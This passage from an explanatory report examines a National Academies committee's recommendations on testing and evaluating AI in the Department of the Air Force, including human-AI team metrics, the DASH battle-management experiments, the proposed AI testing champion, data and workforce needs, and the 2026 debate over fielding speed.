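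The committee also warned against adding AI to old systems as a "sidecar", which was how the department mostly used AI at the time. In Project Maven and later Pentagon projects, the performance of such systems eventually stopped improving. The committee proposed redesigning the whole system around the human and the machine, as the Air Force had done with cockpits. That is practical for a new aircraft but much less so for the many old systems that will stay in service.

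According to the committee, one basic measure of success is whether a person with AI does better than the person alone, the AI alone or the previous version of the combined system. Suppose operators identify 80 percent of targets correctly, the AI 90 percent, and the two together 86 percent. The AI has helped the operators, but they are overruling some of its correct answers. A trial that compared only people with and without AI would not show this. With all three results, commanders might still want a person in charge for legal or moral reasons, but they would know that this lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points.

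In a footnote, the committee conceded that early AI models often do worse than the systems they are meant to replace. A program that applied the committee's measure strictly would reject many first versions before users could give the feedback needed to improve them. The program could instead run the new system alongside the old one until the new one did better. It would have to set a deadline and a required score in advance, or a bad system could remain an "early version" indefinitely.

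### Justified confidence, trustworthiness and assurance

People tend to treat trust as all or nothing, so the committee preferred to speak of *justified confidence*, which rests on evidence and can rise or fall. It took its related definitions from David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses. As the National Academies report explains, Tate calls a system *trustworthy* to the extent that it meets three conditions:

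1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does well what it is intended to do.
2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does not do undesirable things.
3. The people who are meant to work with it dependably employ it correctly.

A system is *assured* when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorize its use in specified contexts. Testing supplies the evidence for that decision. Accuracy tests mostly show whether a system does its job, and red teams can show whether an enemy could make it do something harmful. Only trials with users can show whether people use it correctly.

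Recommendation 3-4 asked the department to agree with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office on a broader definition of AI assurance, which would consider whether a system is trustworthy, appropriately explainable, ethical in its context and "fair to its users". Fairness to users is a better criterion for a personnel tool than for a targeting aid, whose mistakes mainly affect people who never use it. Tate's definition is more useful to testers because it requires them to specify who must be confident and in which context.

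The context matters because evidence from one use may not carry over to another. The committee wrote that continued success in low-risk tasks will generally give users more confidence in high-risk ones. This is probably true, but their confidence may not be justified. A model might correctly flag 99 percent of military trucks and wrongly flag 1 percent of civilian ones. At a depot where 900 of 1,000 trucks are military, it flags 891 military trucks and one civilian truck, so its users see almost no false alarms. In a town where only 10 of 1,000 trucks are military, it flags about 10 military trucks and about 10 civilian ones. Half of its alarms are now wrong, though the model is no worse at recognizing either kind of truck. An enemy using decoys would cause more false alarms.

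Air Force officials have suggested other foundations for trust. Joe Chapa, the service's director of innovation, argued at a conference covered by MeriTalk that trust should come from leadership, culture and risk management as well as technical transparency, because nobody can fully understand how deep neural networks reach their decisions. But encouragement from leaders raises confidence in an AI system whether or not the system is trustworthy. Luke Cropsey, who oversaw the service's battle network programs, gave a more testable answer in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Cropsey wanted to restrict AI to narrow uses in which operators know roughly what the results should look like and can catch mistakes.

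### Trials of human-AI teams

The Air Force has since begun to measure some of this in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which AI helps battle managers plan attacks. DASH 2 ran for two weeks in Las Vegas in August 2025. According to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*, the organizers included the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing, which specializes in how people work with machines. Human-only teams and teams of people with AI competed to match weapons to targets.

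In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said that an algorithm produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the AI was about 400 times as fast as human staff, which is correct per plan (0.8 seconds against 320). But Claude added that not all the AI's plans were viable and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. The Air Force Test Center's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reported that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, only 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, though the organizers thought a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent.

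The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in DASH 3, AI systems planned operations across several domains in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans met the standard. That human plans often fail too tempers Claude's warning about DASH 2. However, comparing the best of several machines with typical human performance favors the machines. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the Air Force had found at least one of the algorithms to be both faster and less prone to error than the people. The Air Force also evaluated the plans itself.

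These figures also compare machines with people, whereas the committee's measure is how well the two perform together. The more recent experiments may help. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reported that a related experiment brought faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines, and Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reported a further round of DASH in September. The claim of better teamwork does concern joint performance, but it needs the same comparisons with people alone and AI alone.

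Checking the plans could become the hardest part of the job. In DASH 2, two vendors' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Even if 97 percent of plans were viable, a batch of ten would contain at least one bad plan about a quarter of the time, assuming errors were independent. Cropsey's safety net works only if operators can spot the bad plans quickly, because checking every plan would use up much of the time the AI had saved.

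Rosen and Anderson-Samways warned in *AI Decision Support Systems* that people under time pressure struggle to verify such recommendations independently. They also noted that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover AI that only recommends targets or ranks courses of action. The committee had cited that directive because it requires weapons to be tested in realistic conditions, including against an adversary. The directive does not cover a planning tool like those tried in DASH, although an enemy could mislead a commander by feeding the tool false data. The committee had reported in Finding 5-3 that the effect of attacks on people working with AI was not well understood. Measuring speed and viability without an attack does not reveal that effect.

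## Leadership, staff and infrastructure: what was proposed and what was done

Continuous retesting, red teams and user trials require trained people, computers and an official who can make programs cooperate. The committee thought the department was short of these, and most of its recommendations are about supplying them. It also set loose deadlines in its National Academies report. It thought the department could appoint an AI testing champion immediately, but that most changes to acquisition, data and training could take three to five years, until late 2026 at the earliest, and that a new testing culture would take longer.

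### The AI testing champion

Three organizations do most of the department's testing. The Air Force Test Center belongs to Air Force Materiel Command, the Air Force Warfare Center belongs to Air Combat Command, and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center reports to the service's chief of staff. A change that affects all three needs a decision from someone above them. In Finding 4-1, the committee concluded that nobody below the secretary of the Air Force and the chiefs of the Air Force and Space Force had the authority to make such changes for AI.

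Recommendation 4-1 was to appoint a champion, a general or senior civilian with experience in both AI and testing, who would report to the secretary. The champion would decide which organization does what, direct the red teams, provide standard contract terms for data, and work out how units could request urgent updates to their models. Electronic warfare units already had an emergency reprogramming procedure that could serve as an example.

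Eglin Air Force Base already had a chief of AI testing. In 2022 the department gave the post to the commander of the 96th Operations Group as a second job, and by early 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton held both, according to the base's *Eglin steps up as proving ground for digital modernization effort*. The committee welcomed the post but thought it carried too little authority. A colonel who runs one group can develop good methods but cannot make other commands adopt them or pay for them. In February 2024, five months after the report came out, the base still described Hamilton as holding both jobs.

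The committee also decided against giving the job to the department's chief data and AI officer, because the work required specialized testing expertise. A second reason, which the committee did not give, is that this officer is responsible for spreading AI through the department and would have to judge the systems that the same office was promoting.

The committee cited as a model the Air Force's response to an earlier Academies study on experimentation. General Mark Welsh, then chief of staff, put General Ellen Pawlikowski in charge of the effort, and she created a planning and experimentation group that still existed in 2023. The committee did not mention in this passage that Pawlikowski chaired the Board when the committee's report appeared.

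The precedent is weaker than the committee suggested. Welsh chartered the new bodies before the study ended, so its final report cannot have caused them. Pawlikowski already led Materiel Command and had its staff and budget. That experience supports giving the job to a powerful commander, whereas a champion with a small new office would have to persuade such commanders.

Although the committee relied heavily on the champion, it took no position on the official's title or location, and it saw possible benefits in separate champions for the Air Force and the Space Force. A champion based in the Test Center might have to direct organizations outside the center's chain of command. With two champions, there would again be nobody below the secretary with authority over AI testing in both services.

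The department does not appear to have announced a champion. The Department of the Air Force (2026) AI strategy, released in April, names no such official and puts the chief data and AI officer in charge of governing AI. In a January memorandum, the Department of War (2026) ordered each service chief to designate an "AI Integration Lead", but that job is to develop AI together with new ways of fighting. Bowman reported in *Generating Excellence* that Air Combat Command had opened an AI division to set its policy and validate tools for operational use. The division could improve testing within that command, but it cannot direct the Test Center.

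### Requirements and major programs

When the committee wrote, a service that wanted a major new system had to take its requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which fixed many of the measures that testers later used. The committee considered the process too slow and rigid for AI. Its report also describes how hard it is to choose what to test against when a system's performance can change with every update. Testers might reject an AI system for missing one narrow requirement even if it did better than expected.

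Recommendation 4-2 was to link AI, where possible, to requirements that officials had already approved, and then develop it in short cycles with feedback from users. Project Maven had done this. Its staff searched the JCIDS databases for existing requests for faster analysis of drone video, matched commercial algorithms to those requests, and set measures that testers could check.

The Air Force can approve a need for faster video analysis without specifying how many vehicles a model may miss. The committee recognized that loose requirements could lead to vague specifications and contracts that did not meet users' needs. It relied on constant discussion among developers, testers and users to prevent this. Discussion can produce a good standard, but users who urgently want a system may agree to lower it. To guard against that, the parties would need to write down the minimum acceptable performance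 before they saw the results.

In August 2025 the Pentagon ordered an end to JCIDS and gave the services more control over their requirements. The change applied to all kinds of weapons, and there is no sign that the committee prompted it. It may shorten the delays, but someone still has to write AI requirements that testers can check. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Nominates First-Ever Chief Modernization Officer* reported in April 2026 that the Air Force was giving responsibility for requirements to a new chief modernization officer, whose announced duties did not include testing.

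The committee also wanted the champion to formally adopt guidance such as the AI buying guide that the department published with MIT in 2022. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026) called this guide the most structured process available to program managers in any service. But it was still informal, and Air Force program offices followed it inconsistently.

Under Recommendation 4-3, the department would build AI into major programs where practical and include its tests in the host system's master plan. This would avoid the problems of adding AI to a finished aircraft, but it could leave AI testing "held hostage" to the aircraft's schedule. One speaker told the committee that a delay in flight testing had held up an AI capability meant for rapid tests. Another described a program owner who tightly restricted updates to the AI on a piece of hardware. The committee proposed doing much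 of the AI testing before installation.

Early testing has limits, and an AI that wins in simulation may still fly in ways that pilots won't accept. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports an example that CNAS researcher Josh Wallin gave at a launch event for a CNAS report. When DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, moved its dogfighting AI from a simulator to a real aircraft, the safety pilots switched it off because of some of the new maneuvers that had impressed people in simulation.

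### Collaborative Combat Aircraft as a test case

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft program is a good test of this advice because AI has been part of the design from the start. The program is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. Its first two prototypes, from General Atomics and Anduril, flew in 2025. The Air Force chose other companies to supply the mission software, so testers can work on the software without waiting for a finished jet.

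A separate project, VENOM, lets AI agents fly modified F-16s with a pilot on board. The Air Force Test Center said in April 2024 that VENOM would speed up tests of autonomy software and inform the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program. By summer 2026 an agent had controlled an F-16 in flight, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. The team spent months on ground tests and many hours in simulators, then flew the modified aircraft to check that they were safe. It gave control to an agent the following month.

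This sequence follows much of the committee's advice. The software flies on a known aircraft before anyone depends on it in a new one. The project also brings together the 96th Test Wing and Air Combat Command's 53rd Wing, although developmental testers did most of the early work. But flight tests of the AI still had to wait for hardware. The F-16s arrived for modification in April 2024 and began these flights more than a year later.

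Results from an F-16 also only partly apply to an uncrewed jet with different handling and sensors. The pilot makes the tests safer but can end a dangerous maneuver before testers learn how it would have turned out. Materiel Command's account omits failure rates, passing scores and rules for retesting updated software. The account is therefore evidence that the Air Force has built a sensible way to test AI in flight, but not that the AI is ready for combat.

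### Data, simulators and paying for tests

The committee wanted the department to treat data as a "first-class citizen", which meant tracking, curating, protecting and storing data for AI developers and testers to use. Recommendation 4-5 called for a new data strategy with a measurable plan, more computing and storage, wider data collection and better simulators. Under Recommendation 3-1, the champion would list the infrastructure needed to retrain models and would work with companies to adapt their products. Without a champion, nobody is clearly responsible for those tasks.

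Testers also needed cloud computing and *digital twins*, computer models that reproduce how a particular object or system behaves. The National Academies report gives the example of BMW, which built and evaluated a virtual car factory two years before production was due to begin. A digital twin of an aircraft could let testers try dangerous or rare situations cheaply. But testers could draw the wrong conclusions from it if engineers changed the aircraft without updating the twin.

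The Board's next study of the subject, the National Academies' *Digital Transformation in the Department of the Air Force* (2025), found this kind of gap. It concluded that the department had "pockets of excellence" but was not on course for a unified digital system. Programs often stopped maintaining their models once the physical system entered service, and later testers had to recreate and revalidate the information at extra cost.

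Contractors also held many of the models. Digital engineering helped the T-7A training jet make its first flight within three years of the start of its design, and the Air Force could check some requirements remotely. But the contract limits kept it from using Boeing's models. The National Academies warned that such restrictions could seriously harm testing. The standard contract terms that the 2023 committee wanted from its champion address the same problem, and without them the Air Force could again be unable to use a contractor's models.

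The 2025 committee also asked for a single senior leader, but for digital transformation, because nobody could make program executives use shared tools. The two committees' similar conclusions suggest that divided authority is a real problem in the department. However, if each new technology had its own leader, several officials would be giving instructions to the same programs, and neither recommendation settles whose instructions would come first.

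Money was another obstacle because Eglin's customers pay for the tests they use, an arrangement the committee called "pay to play". This works reasonably well for an aircraft test that a program has budgeted for years ahead, but a unit whose deployed model suddenly starts missing targets needs a test before the next budget. The committee told leaders to resolve this mismatch but did not specify how. A small reserve for urgent AI tests would be one solution, though officials would have to stop programs from using it for routine work.

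The committee believed that leaders would substantially underestimate the cost of modernizing test facilities, but it gave no estimate of its own. A Pentagon study had found no evidence-based analysis that compared AI testing needs with existing facilities. The committee therefore had good reason to ask for an immediate review of the resources required, but little basis for estimating the shortfall.

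In April 2026 the Department of the Air Force published new data and AI strategies together. The *DAF Data Strategy* aims to make data visible, accessible and trustworthy, among other goals. The department also promised synthetic data, computing that works with poor connections, and common systems for developing and testing models. These commitments closely match Recommendation 4-5 and part of Recommendation 3-1. However, the AI strategy cites only White House and Pentagon documents, so the resemblance is not evidence that the committee prompted the commitments. The department left the details to a later implementation plan.

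### Staff and culture

Several speakers told the committee that the department did not know how many of its people had AI skills, let alone experience in testing AI. Recommendation 4-7 began with a survey, which the committee suggested adapting from a 2019 program in which personnel assessed their knowledge of programming languages. This would be quick, but a useful survey would have to ask about both building and testing models, which require different knowledge.

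Training would have three levels: basic digital skills, practical training for users and mid-level managers, and advanced study for experts. The committee compared the training of testers to law school. All testers would take a common course at the Test Center before specializing, and would keep studying afterward because AI changes quickly. Unlike lawyers, who usually stay in their profession, military personnel regularly change jobs, so the committee wanted the department to track people with AI testing skills throughout their careers and generally keep them in related work.

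Finding suitable people was the hardest part. Harper quoted Jon Elliott, then the Pentagon's chief of AI testing, in *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation*. Elliott said that test experts were always scarce and that few also understood AI. An experienced vehicle tester may know how to judge a truck's reliability by driving it 5,000 miles around a track, but that method does not work for the AI in an autonomous vehicle. The committee proposed transferring people with the right skills, training volunteers and hiring contractors, but expected the department to fall short of demand for at least five years.

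The committee also suggested placing AI testers in operational units. This would help the unit in the committee's thought experiment, which had nobody to maintain its model. Jack Shanahan, a committee member, returned to the idea at the CNAS event in 2025. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, he suggested a special patch for people qualified to test AI within a unit, since sending every update to a central facility would be impractical in a war.

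Testers who work for a system's users could lose some independence. Maven's staff held back a faulty update that users wanted immediately, which would have been harder if the testers had worked for those users. The department could reduce this pressure by having unit testers report their results to a separate test organization. The commander could still accept the risk but could not change the score.

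Some training has followed. By April 2025 the Air Force Test Pilot School, part of the Test Center, had held its first course on testing AI, in partnership with Stanford University. The course is close to what the report proposed in Recommendation 4-6. In 2026 the department approved a plan for hiring and training AI professionals (Military Times, *Air Force releases plan to recruit, retain AI professionals*, 2026). According to Airforce Technology, the plan emphasizes proven skills over completed courses. The service also announced basic AI training for every airman (Aviation A2Z, *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen*, 2026).

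Most of this concerns AI skills in general. Knowing how to use a chatbot safely does not qualify an airman to test a targeting model, and the department's AI strategy contains no count of qualified AI testers. The hiring plan also stems more directly from the Department of War's January memorandum than from the committee's report. The memorandum ordered every military department to submit such a plan within 60 days.

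In May 2025, less than six months after the Pentagon's operational test office issued its AI manual, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Hegseth said a review had found redundant functions. The cut left fewer people to examine test plans and to extend the manual to generative AI. It did not directly remove Air Force testers, because the office oversees tests that the services largely conduct themselves.

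The committee hoped to combine the strengths of the existing test culture with a "more risk-tolerant, agile, and adaptive mindset". It admitted that it did not know of a set method for doing this and warned that hurried changes could do irreversible harm. The department's 2026 strategy calls for a culture of "fail fast, learn faster". That suits experiments in which failure does little harm, but the committee also wanted to preserve the habits that have kept aircrews safe.

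### Reception and the dispute over speed

Casterline, the committee's co-chair, told Federal News Network that one person needed to be responsible for improving AI testing across the department. The department does not appear to have published a formal response to each recommendation.

Later assessments support parts of the committee's diagnosis. Shanahan, who served on the committee and so is not an independent source, said in 2025 that the Pentagon was "not well postured yet" to test AI. Courtney found that the services still had no common standard for how much evidence an AI system needs. An Air Force champion could not solve that problem alone. If the Air Force approved a model for monitoring aircraft engines, the Navy would have to evaluate it from scratch for a similar use on ships.

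Courtney reported that Congress, in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, ordered a Pentagon-level team to be set up by June 2026 to develop standards for AI performance and testing procedures. The team could supply some of the common standards the committee wanted, although lawmakers were not necessarily following the committee's advice.

The main argument against more testing is that it delays useful systems. At the CNAS event, Wallin worried about the Pentagon "getting bogged down in process" if it tested an AI tool for personnel offices the way it tests weapons. The committee had largely anticipated this concern, since it wanted the strictest tests only for critical systems. It also argued that good testing would help the department field AI, because users would have evidence for relying on it. Shanahan added that systems rushed out to compete with China might fail in battle.

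Pentagon policy in 2026 gives speed much higher priority. The January memorandum listed testing among the possible "blockers" to fielding AI and stated that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reported that Hegseth called barriers in testing "operational risks". The memorandum also created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Federal law requires operational testing for major weapons programs, but the detailed AI rules in the 2024 manual are Pentagon policy, so the board could in principle waive many of them.

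The same memorandum set a goal of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Courtney reported that the Air Force routinely took three to six months just to approve software for its networks. Testing also makes the goal hard to meet, because establishing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes roughly 3,000 trials without a failure, or 100 a day for 30 days. Computers can run that many trials of a tool that summarizes documents, if someone can score the answers reliably, but an aircraft cannot fly that many realistic missions in 30 days.

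The Department of the Air Force took a position between the committee's and the memorandum's. Its strategy calls for continuous testing, with more evidence for riskier missions, as the committee had recommended. But it also calls for testers to work "at the speed of war" and produce enough evidence for a rapid decision rather than complete an exhaustive checklist. The committee would probably have accepted that for a maintenance tool, but it had advised caution with weapons until the department had more experience. The strategy does not specify how much evidence would be enough.
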